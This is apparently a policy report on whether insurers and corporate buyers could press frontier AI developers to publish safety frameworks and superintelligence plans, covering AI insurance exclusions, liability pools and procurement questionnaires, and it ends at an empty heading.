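Policies rarely required good security after the sale either. In the first case of its kind, an insurer refused to pay Cottage Health System because Cottage had used factory default settings and out-of-date software, contrary to its application. People in the industry commonly thought Cottage should have negotiated such terms out of its policy.

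Insurers were more effective after an attack than before one. All nine underwriters thought the experts they provided reduced clients' losses, though they had an interest in saying so. For an AI catastrophe, help afterwards would be much less valuable than prevention.

These studies looked at what insurers asked, charged and required. None compared security breaches at similar companies with and without insurance, so they show that the expected incentives were weak, not that insurance had no effect. According to Trout, cyber insurers paid out only 32.4% of their premiums in claims in 2017, the year of the WannaCry and NotPetya attacks. But the industry's profitability doesn't show whether insurance made clients safer, because an insurer can make money just by estimating their total losses correctly.

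Insurers became stricter after a wave of ransomware, in which attackers lock a victim's data and demand payment. The wave began in 2019 and 2020 and surprised insurers, who doubled or tripled many premiums. Trout reports that insurers have since agreed on certain protections to require, such as a second proof of identity at login, and that they now scan clients' systems continuously instead of relying only on yearly forms. Several underwriters in Woods and Moore's study had hoped cover would become scarcer so that they could ask tougher questions.

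Surveys suggest that clients responded. Netwrix's *Half of Organizations with Cyber Insurance Implemented Additional Security Measures to Qualify* (2023) reports a survey of more than 1,600 IT professionals, in which 28% of organisations said they had made changes to reduce their premium and 22% had needed better security to qualify at all. Netwrix sells security products, and nobody checked whether the changes worked. Recamara's *Incident response planning linked to fewer cyber insurance claims* reports a finding by the broker Marsh that companies that rehearsed their response to an attack were 13% less likely to suffer a serious one. But companies that rehearse are probably more careful in other ways too, which may explain some of the difference.

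Insurers' requirements may have improved clients' security. Security improved at about the time the requirements were introduced, but ransomware had frightened companies into improving their defences anyway. Comparing companies that had to meet new requirements at renewal with similar companies whose renewals came later would show much more clearly whether the requirements helped.

Schwarcz and Wolff still say that most insurers set prices by revenue and industry. This fits Trout's account if insurers have changed their requirements more than their pricing. If so, an insurer is more likely to ask a developer for a safety plan as a condition of cover than to offer a discount for one.

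An insurer can easily check whether a client's staff need a second proof of identity to log in, but judging whether a safety plan would work takes far more expertise. Insurers could at least require details that an ordinary underwriter can check, such as the name of the person who can restart training and the date of the last outside review.

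## What insurers have done about AI risk so far

Insurers have mostly responded to AI by covering less of its risk. Since 2025 many large American insurers have asked regulators for permission to exclude AI-related losses from ordinary business policies, and regulators have usually agreed. *The Insurance Industry’s Retreat from AI Threatens to Slow Innovation and Adoption* (2026), a paper from the Washington think tank CSIS, calls this "regulating by withdrawal". Withdrawal gives developers little reason to write a safety plan, because an insurer that won't pay for AI losses has no need to ask how a developer prevents them. A few specialists sell AI cover to customers that undergo tests or answer questions about governance, but the amounts are too small to matter much to a frontier developer.

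### What the exclusions remove

According to the law firm Fenwick, older policies rarely mentioned AI, so they could cover losses from it by default. Insurers became less comfortable with this as lawsuits multiplied. In late 2025 the *Financial Times* reported that AIG, Great American and W. R. Berkley had asked US regulators to let them exclude AI risks from corporate policies. The insurers feared claims worth billions of dollars, according to The Decoder's *Major insurers seek to exclude AI-related risks from corporate policies*. Kevin Kalinich of the insurance broker Aon said insurers could absorb a single $400 million loss, but not a thousand or more linked claims caused by one AI provider's mistake.

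Berkley's exclusion, which it calls "absolute", is the broadest. The insurer wrote it for three kinds of policy: directors and officers (D&O) cover, for company leaders sued over their decisions; errors and omissions (E&O) cover, for professional mistakes; and fiduciary cover, for people who manage employee benefits.

Verisk, whose Insurance Services Office (ISO) writes standard forms for American insurers, followed with optional exclusions that took effect in January 2026. Three of them modify general liability cover, which pays when a business injures people or damages property.

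| Exclusion | Policies | What it removes |
|---|---|---|
| CG 40 47 | Commercial general liability | Bodily injury, property damage, and "personal and advertising injury" (such as libel) arising from generative AI |
| CG 40 48 | Commercial general liability | Only the personal and advertising injury |
| CG 35 08 | Liability for products and completed work | Bodily injury and property damage arising from generative AI |
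| Berkley's "absolute" exclusion | D&O, E&O and fiduciary | Claims arising from anyone's use, deployment or development of AI, from the company's statements about AI, from AI laws, or from demands that the company deal with AI risks |

For example, if a family sued a developer because a chatbot had encouraged a relative's suicide, CG 40 47 could remove coverage for the claim, but CG 40 48 would not.

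The exclusions apply to AI developers and to businesses that merely use AI. Verisk's forms define generative AI as a trained system that can create "content or responses", according to *Verisk to Roll Out New General Liability Exclusions for Generative AI Exposures*, an article from Big “I”, a trade association of insurance agents. Berkley's definition also includes systems that make predictions or recommendations, so it might apply to a spam filter. Fehling, Levine and Bundschuh, two lawyers and an insurance broker, warn in *The Hidden C-Suite Risk Of AI Failures* that a business could lose cover because a supplier's AI failed.

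Developers have more to lose from these exclusions, though, because nearly everything a frontier developer sells is AI. An accountancy firm would still be covered for most of what it does. Developers' reliance on AI may also help them challenge an exclusion in court. Policyholder Pulse's *AI Exclusions in Insurance Policies* notes that courts often refuse to read an exclusion so broadly that it "swallows" the cover a client paid for, and that this argument may be especially strong for technology companies. Courts also generally make an insurer defend a whole lawsuit if the policy might cover any part of it. It is still uncertain how they will treat the AI exclusions.

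### How many insurers use them

When Verisk announced its forms, one expert predicted that 95% of insurers would use them immediately. Insurers moved quickly to get permission. *ISO's generative AI exclusion is already on thousands of CGL policies* (Rosanes, 2026) reports that by April 2026 Berkley, Chubb, Travelers, Berkshire Hathaway and AIG had all filed to adopt Verisk's forms or their own equivalents. CSIS counts more than 60 property and casualty insurers that filed for AI exclusions in 2026, and cites an April report that state regulators had approved more than 80% of requests from subsidiaries of large insurers.

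The most detailed count comes from Trades Coverage, an insurance marketplace for contractors. Rosanes reports in *The AI clause that may already be on your contractor client's policy* that the marketplace found 4,078 state-level records of generative AI exclusions up to 31 July 2026, compared with none in mid-2025, and that 2,369 of them were already in force.

These are records of filings, however, and a filing only allows an insurer to use an exclusion. An insurer that filed the same form in 50 places would create 50 records, so 60 insurers could produce 3,000 records without adding the exclusion to any policy. The count therefore doesn't establish the headline claim that the exclusion is "already on thousands" of policies, though the claim may well be true.

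Other reports suggest that insurers were slower to use the exclusions than to obtain them. In April, the law firm Jones Day's *“A-Eye” on Coverage* still considered many AI losses covered by existing policies. In September, nine months after the forms took effect, *Most carriers are silent on AI* (Rosanes, 2026) found no clear standard in the market. An expert quoted by Insurance Journal (2026) had expected some insurers to charge extra for AI risks instead, because aggressive exclusions could make their policies less attractive.

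Brokers have also resisted AI exclusions. In October John Doyle, chief executive of the broker Marsh, said that a broad exclusion could create "real confusion and uncertainty" (Saini, 2026, *Broad AI Exclusions in Insurance Policies Could Create Uncertainty, Marsh CEO Says*). But by mid-November the exclusions were spreading through both general liability and E&O policies, according to *Why your clients probably aren’t covered for AI* (Lucas, 2026). Nobody appears to publish the share of renewed policies that contain an exclusion, which would show how far they have spread.

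### Why an exclusion may discourage publication

Berkley's exclusion, which National Law Review's *The Continued Proliferation of AI Exclusions* prints in full, removes cover for claims over "inadequate or deficient policies" on AI and for claims over the failure to have any. It applies equally to a developer with a good safety plan and one with no plan, so a developer can't regain cover by writing a better plan.

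The second part of the exclusion could discourage developers from publishing plans. It removes cover for claims based on a company's "statements, disclosures, or representations" about AI, and a published superintelligence plan would consist almost entirely of such statements. Suppose a developer announced that it would halt training at a certain capability level, trained past it, and was sued by shareholders who said it had misled them. If its D&O policy contained this exclusion, its directors might have to pay for their own defence unless the company could pay for them. Because of that risk, their lawyers would probably advise them to promise less.

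An insurer could avoid this by keeping the exclusion for false statements about AI but restoring cover for honest statements in a published safety plan, including predictions that turn out to be wrong. This would cost the insurer money, since it would be taking on lawsuits it had just excluded. The cover might still be worth offering, because it would give the insurer good reason to read the plan first.

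### What the new AI policies require

Several insurers have instead begun to sell policies that explicitly cover AI. They ask for more information than an ordinary insurer does, but mostly about how a particular product performs.

| Insurer | What it covers | What it wants to see |
|---|---|---|
| Munich Re | A failure of an AI product to perform as promised | Evidence of how well the product works, which Munich Re evaluates itself |
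| Armilla, with insurers at Lloyd's of London | Losses and legal claims when an AI system performs worse than expected | An assessment of the system before cover starts |
| Artificial Intelligence Underwriting Company (AIUC) | Losses caused by AI agents | An audit and tests against its own standard, AIUC-1 |
| Beazley | Businesses whose risks include AI | Answers to structured questions about AI governance |

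Munich Re's cover can work like a warranty. In an example from CSIS, Munich Re evaluates an AI tool for screening mortgages, then insures its performance. Similarly, if an assessment found that a chatbot answered correctly 95% of the time and its accuracy later fell to 85%, Armilla's policy could pay for the resulting losses. Both insurers can work out what they are promising because the product already exists and they can measure how well it performs.

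AIUC-1 is closer to a safety standard. It covers AI agents, which act on a user's behalf, and sets requirements for data and privacy, security, safety, reliability, accountability and harm to society. AIUC combines the standard with audits and insurance, so a company that passes can show customers both a certificate and a policy. ElevenLabs, which makes voice agents, was an early buyer.

A company could meet these requirements without publishing a frontier safety framework or a superintelligence plan. An agent that handles refunds can pass thousands of tests even if the developer of its underlying model doesn't know how to control a far more capable successor. AIUC-1's requirements on harm to society, such as preventing misuse of an agent for cyberattacks, overlap with a safety framework. But they concern what the agent's supplier has done, while a framework deals with decisions that only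 the model's developer can make.

The limits on specialist AI cover are also small. CSIS puts the highest at $25–50 million per client. That may be plenty for a company selling a customer-service agent, the kind of buyer these products suit. In June 2026, the British insurer CFC added explicit AI cover to seven of its product lines. This may eventually spread AI cover more widely than the specialist policies do, because CFC's customers don't have to buy a separate product.

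### What OpenAI and Anthropic can insure

OpenAI had obtained up to $300 million of cover for emerging AI risks by October 2025, according to a *Financial Times* report summarised by Insurance Journal (2025). Another of the newspaper's sources said the figure was much lower. All agreed the cover fell far short of what OpenAI would need if it lost a series of multibillion-dollar lawsuits.

The same report said that OpenAI and Anthropic were considering using investors' money to settle claims. OpenAI had also discussed insuring itself through a subsidiary known as a captive. Neither arrangement involves an outside underwriter who might ask for a safety plan.

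Anthropic has already had to rely on its own money. It agreed to pay $1.5 billion to settle claims over pirated books, though EconoFact notes that it was unclear how much of that Anthropic would pay directly. OpenAI's disputed $300 million in coverage would have met only a fifth of the settlement. Semafor's *Insurers grapple with covering AI claims* (2025) describes the same plans to bypass insurers.

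Anthropic had to warn investors about risks to its business in its *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026), which it filed on 26 October as it prepared to sell shares to the public. Sellers (2026) reports in *Anthropic's IPO filing admits a worst-case AI disaster could be too big* that the company's insurance had not fully paid for the settlement. The filing also disclosed uncapped indemnities, which are promises to pay another party's losses without limit, and rising costs for directors' and officers' (D&O) insurance.

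*Anthropic warns its insurance may not cover a 'catastrophic AI-related incident'* (Zeballos-Roig, 2026) quotes the company's IPO filing as saying that its current policies "may not provide sufficient coverage" for a catastrophe. EconoTimes' *Anthropic IPO Filing Warns Catastrophic AI Losses Could Exceed Insurance Capacity* (2026) adds that one insurer, or even the whole industry, might lack the capacity or expertise to cover the harm from a severe incident. The disclosure was new and useful, but securities law explains it better than pressure from insurers does.

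In *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, Mowshowitz (2026) found that the filing mentioned existential risk only briefly and treated alignment mostly as an ordinary problem. By his reading, Anthropic told investors that it would lose to rivals unless it achieved recursive self-improvement, meaning AI that builds better AI. An underwriter who took both parts of the filing seriously would ask how the company meant to keep that process safe.

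Whether Anthropic would have to answer depends on how much it needs the insurance. Mowshowitz reports that it had $131 billion on hand. The largest specialist AI policy would add about 0.04% to that, and $500 million, which Trout considers close to the most anyone would sell against an AI catastrophe, would add 0.4%. Much of Anthropic's cash will go to computing, for which it has committed roughly $800 billion, but it can still pay for ordinary accidents itself. No available policy would come close to covering a catastrophe.

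D&O cover may be the exception, because directors want it for their own protection and they also decide what the company publishes. They would take notice if an insurer demanded to see a superintelligence plan before renewing. Anthropic's D&O costs are rising, but the reason is unclear. Any company about to sell shares to the public can expect more lawsuits from shareholders, with or without a safety plan.

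### Compulsory liability cover

A government could give insurers more power by making frontier developers buy liability insurance before they train or release a model. Trout recommended this in *Liability and Insurance for Catastrophic Losses*, a 2024 paper on lessons from nuclear power. Developers would be liable for catastrophic accidents up to a fixed amount, even if they had not been careless, and would have to insure that liability. They could then no longer avoid an underwriter's questions by paying claims themselves.

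Compulsory insurance can be powerful. In 2012, according to CSIS, the United States and its European allies cut off liability insurance for tankers carrying Iranian oil. Nearly all major oil ports require that insurance, so owners stopped carrying the oil and Iran's exports fell sharply. In a milder example, Massachusetts made car insurance compulsory in 1927, and every other state except New Hampshire eventually followed.

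The main objection to mandatory insurance is that insurers may not be willing to sell it. If the law required $10 billion of cover and the market offered $500 million, developers would have to stop work, and a few insurance executives would in effect have banned frontier AI. That would be a strange way to make such a large decision, though some people who want a slowdown might welcome it. CSIS acknowledges that private insurers are not democratically accountable and don't have to consider the public interest. If legislators instead required only as much insurance as developers could buy, insurers would still have no stake in the worst disasters.

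The law could help insurers obtain information, though. In a 2025 assessment cited by CSIS, the Geneva Association, an insurance research body, tested generative AI against nine criteria for an insurable risk. Generative AI failed three outright because insurers couldn't put a ceiling on the losses, didn't know how often they would happen, and couldn't see how clients used and controlled their AI. A safety plan would do little to solve the first two problems but could directly help with the third, which CSIS considers the most fundamental. CSIS recommends that governments license independent organisations to check clients' safeguards, which would suit insurers better than an unaudited plan.

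### A shared pool on the nuclear model

The Price-Anderson Act of 1957 deals with a similar shortage of insurance for American nuclear power. It now works in layers:

1. The operator of a large reactor site buys as much private insurance as the market offers, currently about $500 million.
2. If an accident costs more, the operators of all the country's large reactors contribute up to a fixed amount per reactor. Together, the first two layers provide about $16 billion.
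3. If that isn't enough, Congress decides what to do next. The operators owe nothing beyond their fixed contributions.

CSIS wants Congress to prepare a layered federal backstop of this kind for catastrophic AI losses that hit many policyholders at once, but to introduce it in stages. The second layer is the most relevant to safety plans. If an accident at OpenAI could cost Anthropic billions of dollars, Anthropic would want to know how OpenAI decided when to stop training. Anthropic might also be better able than any insurer to judge that decision.

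Nuclear operators inspect one another through the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations, which they created after the 1979 accident at Three Mile Island. The institute sends experienced staff to evaluate plants and keeps its reports confidential, partly so that operators will be frank with it. An AI insurance pool could similarly get developers to share superintelligence plans with their competitors but not with the public, unless the law also required publication.

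Critics of Price-Anderson object chiefly to its cap on what the industry pays. They see the cap as a subsidy, because the public bears any damage above it and operators have less reason to prevent the worst accidents. The cap would matter even more for AI, where the largest conceivable losses far exceed the $16 billion nuclear pool. AI also has far fewer companies to share the cost. Five frontier developers would each have to pledge more than $3 billion to match that pool. Anthropic could probably find the money, but a flaw common to several developers' models could cause accidents at all of them at once, leaving no unaffected developer to help pay.

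### The state as insurer of last resort

A government can also insure the risks that private insurers won't. In another 2024 paper, *Insuring Uninsurable Risks from AI*, Trout proposed requiring developers to pay the state a fee based on how much catastrophic risk they create. The state would set the fee by surveying experts, including the developers' own, using a scoring method that rewards honest answers. It would spend the money on safety research.

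The proposal has a major advantage over private insurance because a government could charge a developer for its whole contribution to catastrophic risk, including the risk of disasters that would leave nobody to make a claim. A private insurer cares only about losses up to the policy's limit. If a credible superintelligence plan halved the experts' estimate of the risk, the developer's fee would also halve, so the developer would have a strong reason to show them the plan.

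Governments rarely charge the full price for risk. The US flood insurance programme long charged many homeowners too little and borrowed heavily to pay claims, and Congress cancelled $16 billion of its debt in 2017. An AI fee would face similar pressure to be set too low, both from a few very rich companies and from politicians who want their country to lead in AI. According to CSIS, China already uses state insurance policy to speed up the adoption of AI. Cheap state cover could give developers less reason to be careful than they have now. Experts also disagree enormously about the chance of catastrophe, so a developer would have ample grounds to dispute its bill.

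### How the record grades

| What an insurer could demand from a frontier developer | Grade |
|---|---|
| A published or improved safety framework | Untried |
| A published superintelligence plan | Untried |

The exclusions don't count as demands, because a developer can't get its cover back by publishing anything. Beazley's questions do count, but they concern AI governance in general and the answers go to the insurer. These grades are provisional because underwriting is private. An insurer may have asked a developer for its safety plan, and the developer may have improved a document as a result without explaining why.

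Filings with state regulators could provide evidence, for example if one included a clause that restores AI cover to a developer that publishes a safety framework and follows it. Such a clause would be the first dated, public demand of this kind, and the grade would then depend on how developers responded. But an absence of such filings would prove little, because American insurers that specialise in unusual risks can generally sell policies without filing the wording first, and a frontier developer would probably need one of these insurers.

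A developer's own disclosures would be stronger evidence. If Anthropic told shareholders that its directors and officers (D&O) insurers had made renewal conditional on a published plan for superintelligence, and it then published one, that would document the insurers' influence. Shareholders can also ask the company what its insurers wanted to know about safety, and ask to see its answers.

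## Making safety disclosure a condition of enterprise purchasing

Large organisations check suppliers before and during a contract, a process known as due diligence. They could use it to ask an AI developer for a safety framework or a superintelligence plan, but few seem to. The standard questionnaires deal mostly with data security and privacy, and there is no known case of a customer getting a frontier developer to publish a safety framework. In the best-documented customer demand of 2026, the Pentagon instead pressed Anthropic to drop limits on how the military could use its models.

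### Due diligence in order

1. Risk tier. The buyer decides how much could go wrong, and so how closely to look. State bodies in California, for example, can use the California Department of Technology's *Generative Artificial Intelligence Risk Assessment* (2025). Tiers usually depend on what the buyer will do with the product. A chatbot that drafts newsletters would land in a low tier even if its developer were close to building superintelligence. A buyer who cares about that needs a separate trigger, such as "any product that runs on a frontier model".
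2. Questionnaire. The supplier answers written questions, usually from a standard set that saves both sides work.
3. Evidence. The buyer asks for the documents behind the answers. The Cloud Security Alliance's *AICMv1.1 Implementation Guidelines for AI Customers (AIC)* advise buyers to get the provider's audit report or certificate and look for gaps that matter to their own use. If the evidence is a safety framework on a website, the buyer should save a dated copy.
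4. Scoring. The buyer turns the answers into points, or sets conditions that a supplier must meet to stay in the running.
5. Contract. The buyer gets the important answers written in as promises. Otherwise the supplier may be free to change its practices the day after signing.
6. Monitoring. The buyer checks that the answers are still true. Annual checks are common but too slow for safety frameworks. Anthropic had five versions of its framework in force between February and July 2026. A buyer who looked every January would learn about eleven months late that Anthropic had dropped its commitment to pause.

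A buyer has the most power just before the contract, when the supplier has spent months on the sale and expects to win it.

### What the standard questionnaires cover

Three questionnaires are widely used. The Standardized Information Gathering questionnaire (SIG) comes from Shared Assessments, a membership organisation for people who manage supplier risk. The AI-CAIQ comes from the Cloud Security Alliance, an industry body. HECVAT 4 comes from EDUCAUSE, an association for university technology staff.

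| Questionnaire | Size | Main AI topics | Closest item to a safety framework |
|---|---|---|---|
| SIG, 2026 edition | Varies with the buyer's settings | Oversight of data collection, training, deployment and monitoring | References to the ISO/IEC 42001 standard |
| AI-CAIQ v1.1 | 320 questions on 247 controls | Security, privacy, governance and resilience of AI systems | A documented programme for managing AI risk |
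| HECVAT 4 | 321 questions, 32 of them on AI | Use of the customer's data, logging, switching off AI features | AI policies that the supplier has made public |

Shared Assessments' *Coming Soon* (2025) presents the SIG questionnaire's new AI material as a way to check suppliers for fairness, transparency and accountability. The questionnaire has had an AI section since 2024, and Mitratech's *SIG 2024* lists safety among that section's concerns, along with privacy, reliability and several others. In such lists, "safety" usually means that the product won't harm the people who use it. Neither description mentions a safety framework.

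The AI-CAIQ is easier to examine because the Cloud Security Alliance publishes the controls behind it. According to its *AI Consensus Assessments Initiative Questionnaire (AI-CAIQ) v1.1* (2026), a typical question is whether the supplier reviews its audit policies every year, and the supplier has to justify its answers. Open Security Architecture's *CSA AI Controls Matrix v1.0.3* lists the titles of all 243 controls in the previous version. Twenty-one are about encryption and 15 are about data centres, including the security of their cabling. No title mentions dangerous capabilities, catastrophic risk or a published framework.

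Two controls in the Cloud Security Alliance's *AICMv1.1 Implementation Guidelines for Model Providers (MP)* (2026) come fairly close to requiring a published safety plan. One requires a formal programme, sponsored by the company's leaders, for managing AI risks such as biased data, models whose performance drifts, and "unintended outcomes". The other requires developers to assess an AI system's effects regularly, including those on society, and to explain the process to "all relevant stakeholders". But a developer could satisfy both without saying when it would stop training a model.

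Security questions are still somewhat relevant to catastrophic risk. The list of titles includes "AI Sandboxing", which is relevant to failures like the Hugging Face breach. Virtualization Review's *Cloud Security AI Controls Matrix Turns AI Governance Into Assessment Framework* (2026) adds that the 13 model security controls cover protecting model weights.

Another control requires the supplier to document every law that applies to it, which for a large frontier developer includes California's SB 53. A buyer can therefore ask the developer to support its answer on this control with the safety framework that SB 53 requires and proof that it follows that framework.

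HECVAT 4 has an AI section that applies only if the supplier uses AI or plans to within 12 months. According to SaltyCloud's *HECVAT 4.0*, the section covers whether the supplier tunes its models on customers' queries and uploads, whether it can remove sensitive data from a training set, and whether someone can quickly switch off the AI features. SaltyCloud calls this last control a "kill switch", but it turns off a feature in the customer's software and is unrelated to halting the development of a dangerous model.

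Under one item in HECVAT 4, suppliers should have formal AI policies that are "publicly articulated". A page of general principles would probably meet this standard, so a university that wants more has to ask for it.

Other questionnaires have a similar focus. ProcessUnity, a risk-management software company, scheduled the release of an AI section with eight controls, including a log of every model version, for March 2026. GovRAMP's *AI Self Reporting Addendum*, a form for suppliers to American state and local governments, has questions on whether administrators can disable AI features and whether users know they are dealing with AI.

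None of these questionnaires appears to ask for a safety framework by name or for a superintelligence plan. The reason is commercial. Buyers use due diligence to protect themselves from losses, and a developer's lack of a superintelligence plan doesn't make a university's timetable software less reliable. If a superintelligent system went wrong, the harm would fall on everyone, so no single buyer gains much by asking.

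A university that wants to ask anyway can do so at no cost, because EDUCAUSE lets institutions modify HECVAT 4 for their own needs, according to EDUCAUSE's *Higher Education Community Vendor Assessment Toolkit*. Four questions would cover the main points:

- Which company developed the underlying model, and where has it published its safety framework?
- Which commitments has it removed or weakened in the past 12 months?
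- At what capability level would it stop training, and who would decide?
- Does it have a written plan for keeping a superintelligent system safe, and where can the public read it?

### What an ISO/IEC 42001 certificate proves

ISO/IEC 42001 is an international standard for an AI management system, meaning the policies, responsibilities and reviews through which an organisation governs its AI. According to the Cloud Security Alliance, the standard requires an organisation to establish, implement, maintain and continually improve that system. An outside auditor examines the organisation and issues a certificate if it conforms.

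The certificate is evidence that a company has a process and that an independent party has reviewed it, but it doesn't show that any particular model is safe. Two developers could hold the same certificate even if one had strict rules on when to halt training and the other had none. The standard doesn't require either to publish a safety framework.

Buyers should read the certificate's scope, which lists the products and activities the auditor examined. A certificate for a developer's business chatbot may not cover the developer's research on future models, the work that matters most for superintelligence. A buyer could ask the developer to extend the scope at the next audit.

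### Three contract terms

A buyer could ask for the following terms, which a lawyer would need to adapt.

1. A published framework. "For as long as this contract lasts, the developer will keep a safety framework on its public website. The framework will state which dangerous capabilities the developer tests for, at what level it will stop training or release, and who makes that decision."
2. Notice of material changes. "The developer will tell the customer at least 30 days before a material change to the framework takes effect, give its reasons and supply a marked-up comparison with the previous version. A change is material if it removes or weakens a commitment, raises a threshold or changes who decides. In an emergency, the developer may give notice within five days after the change."
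3. A right to leave. "If the developer withdraws the framework or weakens a commitment to stop, the customer may end the contract within 90 days without penalty. The developer will refund fees paid in advance and keep the service running at the same price for six months while the customer moves."

The definition of "material" matters more than the notice period. When Anthropic rewrote its framework in February, a customer with only a right to "be informed" would have had to notice that the pause commitment was missing without a marked-up comparison. The notice term would also require developers to tell customers before a change takes effect, whereas California's law lets developers publish the change afterwards.

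A buyer who wants a superintelligence plan could change the first term to require one, but no developer could honestly agree to that today. A more realistic term would require the developer to state publicly, within three months of signing, whether it has such a plan.

### What a large supplier would refuse

No frontier developer appears to have published a contract with any of these terms. The burden each term would impose gives some idea of how the negotiation would go.

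A developer that already has to publish a framework by law could meet the first term with little extra effort. The developer would probably strike out the list of contents and offer a link to whatever policies it publishes "from time to time". A buyer who accepts that wording gains almost nothing, because the developer can remove everything in the document without breaking the contract.

The developer would prefer to tell everyone at the same time about a change to its safety plan. A company with thousands of customers doesn't want to manage private warnings, and one with public shareholders has to be careful about giving important news to a few people early. Emailing customers on the day of the change would be a reasonable compromise.

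The developer would resist the right to leave most strongly, since it would make revenue depend on a document that has little to do with the service. It might let the customer leave only if a change makes the customer's own product worse, which would never be true of a weaker rule for training future models. A buyer that can't get the right to leave could sign for one year instead of three. It would have much the same freedom at renewal, though it may lose a discount.

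The largest suppliers would almost certainly refuse to guarantee that they will follow their frameworks, because if every contract included that guarantee, one broken commitment could bring claims from thousands of customers.

Safety commitments can also disrupt the buyers who ask for them, because a developer that keeps a promise to halt might withdraw a model its customers rely on. Access can end suddenly. In June 2026 the US Commerce Department ordered the suspension of Anthropic's Fable 5 within days of its release, according to the Future of Life Institute. A buyer could ask the developer to keep an older model available during any halt, so that the buyer's own managers aren't left hoping the developer will break its promise.

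### A $20 million contract

Suppose a bank wants to buy an AI service for $20 million a year. Developer A has the better model but no published safety framework, and the contract would be worth 0.1% of its $20 billion yearly revenue. Developer B has a weaker model and a good framework. The bank scores both developers out of 100.

| | Maximum | Developer A | Developer B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Capability | 60 | 55 | 40 |
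| Price and security | 30 | 25 | 25 |
| Safety disclosure | 10 | 0 | 10 |
| Total | 100 | 80 | 75 |

B gets all 10 points for disclosure and A gets none, but A still wins because it leads by 15 points on capability. If the bank gave disclosure more weight and shrank the other categories in proportion, B would win only if disclosure were worth more than 14.3 points. A's sales team can work this out, so it has no reason to ask its managers for a framework.

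If the bank instead uses a pass-or-fail rule and accepts bids only from developers with a published framework, A has to publish one or lose the contract. HECVAT 4 has a box for marking a question "non-negotiable", but EDUCAUSE's *How to Use the Higher Education Community Vendor Assessment Toolkit* shows that ticking it only copies the question to a separate sheet for review. The buyer still needs its own rule for rejecting bids with a bad answer to that question.

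If A refuses, the rule leaves the bank with the weaker model. A salesperson who suspects the bank will make an exception for the best product will wait for that exception. The bank should therefore announce the rule before anyone bids and decide in advance who, if anyone, may waive it.

The bank's $20 million a year would easily cover the cost of writing a document, but not of a promise that might slow A down. A takes in about $385 million a week, so a halt that cost it just over 5% of one week's revenue would wipe out a year's income from the bank. A is likely to publish the weakest framework that passes. The bank can prevent this by specifying the contents, but the more it demands, the less likely its contract is to be worth the trouble for A.

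### Joint purchasing

Fifty buyers with contracts of that size would represent $1 billion, or 5% of A's revenue. Senior managers would notice that much revenue, and it would make a costly promise easier to justify.

Universities already share a supplier questionnaire, HECVAT, which more than 250 institutions use. EDUCAUSE's *HECVAT 4* (2025) explains that a supplier needs to complete it only once a year and can send the same answers to everyone. If EDUCAUSE added a question about safety frameworks, every supplier of AI products would be asked it without any university having to negotiate. But universities would still buy separately, and each would decide for itself whether a bad answer matters.

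Small buyers have the most to gain from buying jointly with others. EDUCAUSE's *AI Procurement in Higher Education* illustrates this with the story of Lila, who easily got special deals at a prestigious research university because suppliers liked to advertise the connection. When she moved to a less famous university, suppliers had no such interest.

Internal divisions may also weaken buyers. In a 2021 mailing-list discussion of suppliers who refuse the questionnaire, Andy Powell noted that his office couldn't always stop another department from buying the software it wanted. A safety condition set by the security team won't work if the marketing department can buy the product with its own budget. Businesses that compete with one another also need advice from a competition lawyer before they agree to reject a supplier together.

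### Resellers and the small number of suppliers

Many customers have no contract with a frontier developer because they buy its model through a cloud company or inside another firm's software. A small software firm can't promise what OpenAI will publish, but it can agree to use only models whose developers publish a safety framework, and to switch within a set time if a developer stops publishing one. A big cloud company is a better target for customer pressure because a developer depends on it for far more revenue than on any one customer.

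Buyers can pass conditions down a supply chain. The Next Web (2026) reported that after the Pentagon's dispute with Anthropic, defence contractors had to certify that they didn't use Claude in their work for the Pentagon. A state government or a large hospital group could similarly require its suppliers to certify that the developers whose AI they use publish safety plans.

Purchasing conditions can achieve only so much because there are few suppliers, and a buyer that rejects one or two of the main developers has few alternatives left. A buyer that demanded a superintelligence plan would probably have to drop the condition, since none of the best-known developers would meet it. Demanding a basic framework would change nothing because all of them would pass. A buyer can get more from a condition that one leading developer meets and the others could copy, such as dated public safety goals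 or a published whistleblowing policy.

A demand for a basic framework would make more difference at Mistral, Alibaba Cloud, DeepSeek and Z.ai, which had none in June 2026. But anyone can download many of their models, and a customer who runs a downloaded model may never sign a contract with the developer. Mistral is perhaps the most exposed to customer pressure, because it also sells services to European businesses and public bodies. It has signed the Seoul commitments, so customers would be asking for something it has already promised.

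### What customers have obtained

Customers have had more success with security and data. The Cloud Security Alliance runs a public registry where Anthropic and the software companies Sierra and Zendesk have posted ISO/IEC 42001 certificates. The alliance's *Listings for OpenAI* shows a security self-assessment for OpenAI's business products, listed since April 2024. The alliance says Microsoft and Zendesk were the first to gain the registry's newer recognition for AI. One badge in that scheme is a convenient filter but weaker evidence than an audit, because it relies on an AI system to score the supplier's own answers on completeness, clarity and the maturity of its governance.

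Large suppliers have also made their documents easier to get. UpGuard, which sells software for checking suppliers, says that Microsoft, Google and Atlassian now run portals where universities can request a completed HECVAT. Visitors may need permission to see the documents, so suppliers can satisfy customers without informing the public.

Leading developers now commonly promise not to train on data that business customers submit unless the customers agree. OpenAI adopted that rule for its programming interface in March 2023 and presented it as a response to customer feedback. That explanation is plausible, although it makes OpenAI look good and concern about privacy law could have led to the same change. Companies were refusing to send confidential material to a system that might learn from it, so OpenAI could win sales by changing the rule. A safety framework does not remove a comparable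 obstacle to a sale.

Individual buyers can get private answers by insisting on them. UMass requires a completed HECVAT questionnaire from every supplier with AI or machine-learning products. McClenon (2021), in *HECVAT*, recalled that when suppliers offered a state college in New York a meeting instead of a completed form, he refused, and in many cases the form arrived three to seven days later. This is one administrator's recollection, from before the questionnaire had an AI section, but it suggests that a supplier's first refusal is often a negotiating position. However, the suppliers only had to complete a form, and nobody asked them to publish anything.

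### Whether buyers choose suppliers for their safety

Amodei says customers sometimes reward responsible practices. No published survey appears to have tested whether a safety framework changes which developer a business chooses. The closest figures are about how prepared buyers are. SaltyCloud reports that 63% of higher-education institutions lack a formal process for managing risk from suppliers, and only 39% have acceptable-use policies that deal with AI. SaltyCloud sells software for this work, so it benefits if universities seem unprepared. If the figures are roughly right, many universities have no step at which they could ask suppliers about a safety framework.

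To find out how much extra enterprise customers would pay for a supplier that publishes a safety framework, researchers could ask purchasing staff to choose between pairs of invented suppliers that differ in price, capability and whether they publish one. Scores from real public tenders would be better evidence, because the officials who gave them were spending money. A simple survey wouldn't settle the question, because hardly anyone would tell a researcher that safety doesn't matter, and many who said it did would be thinking of data leaks.

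### The Pentagon's demand on Anthropic

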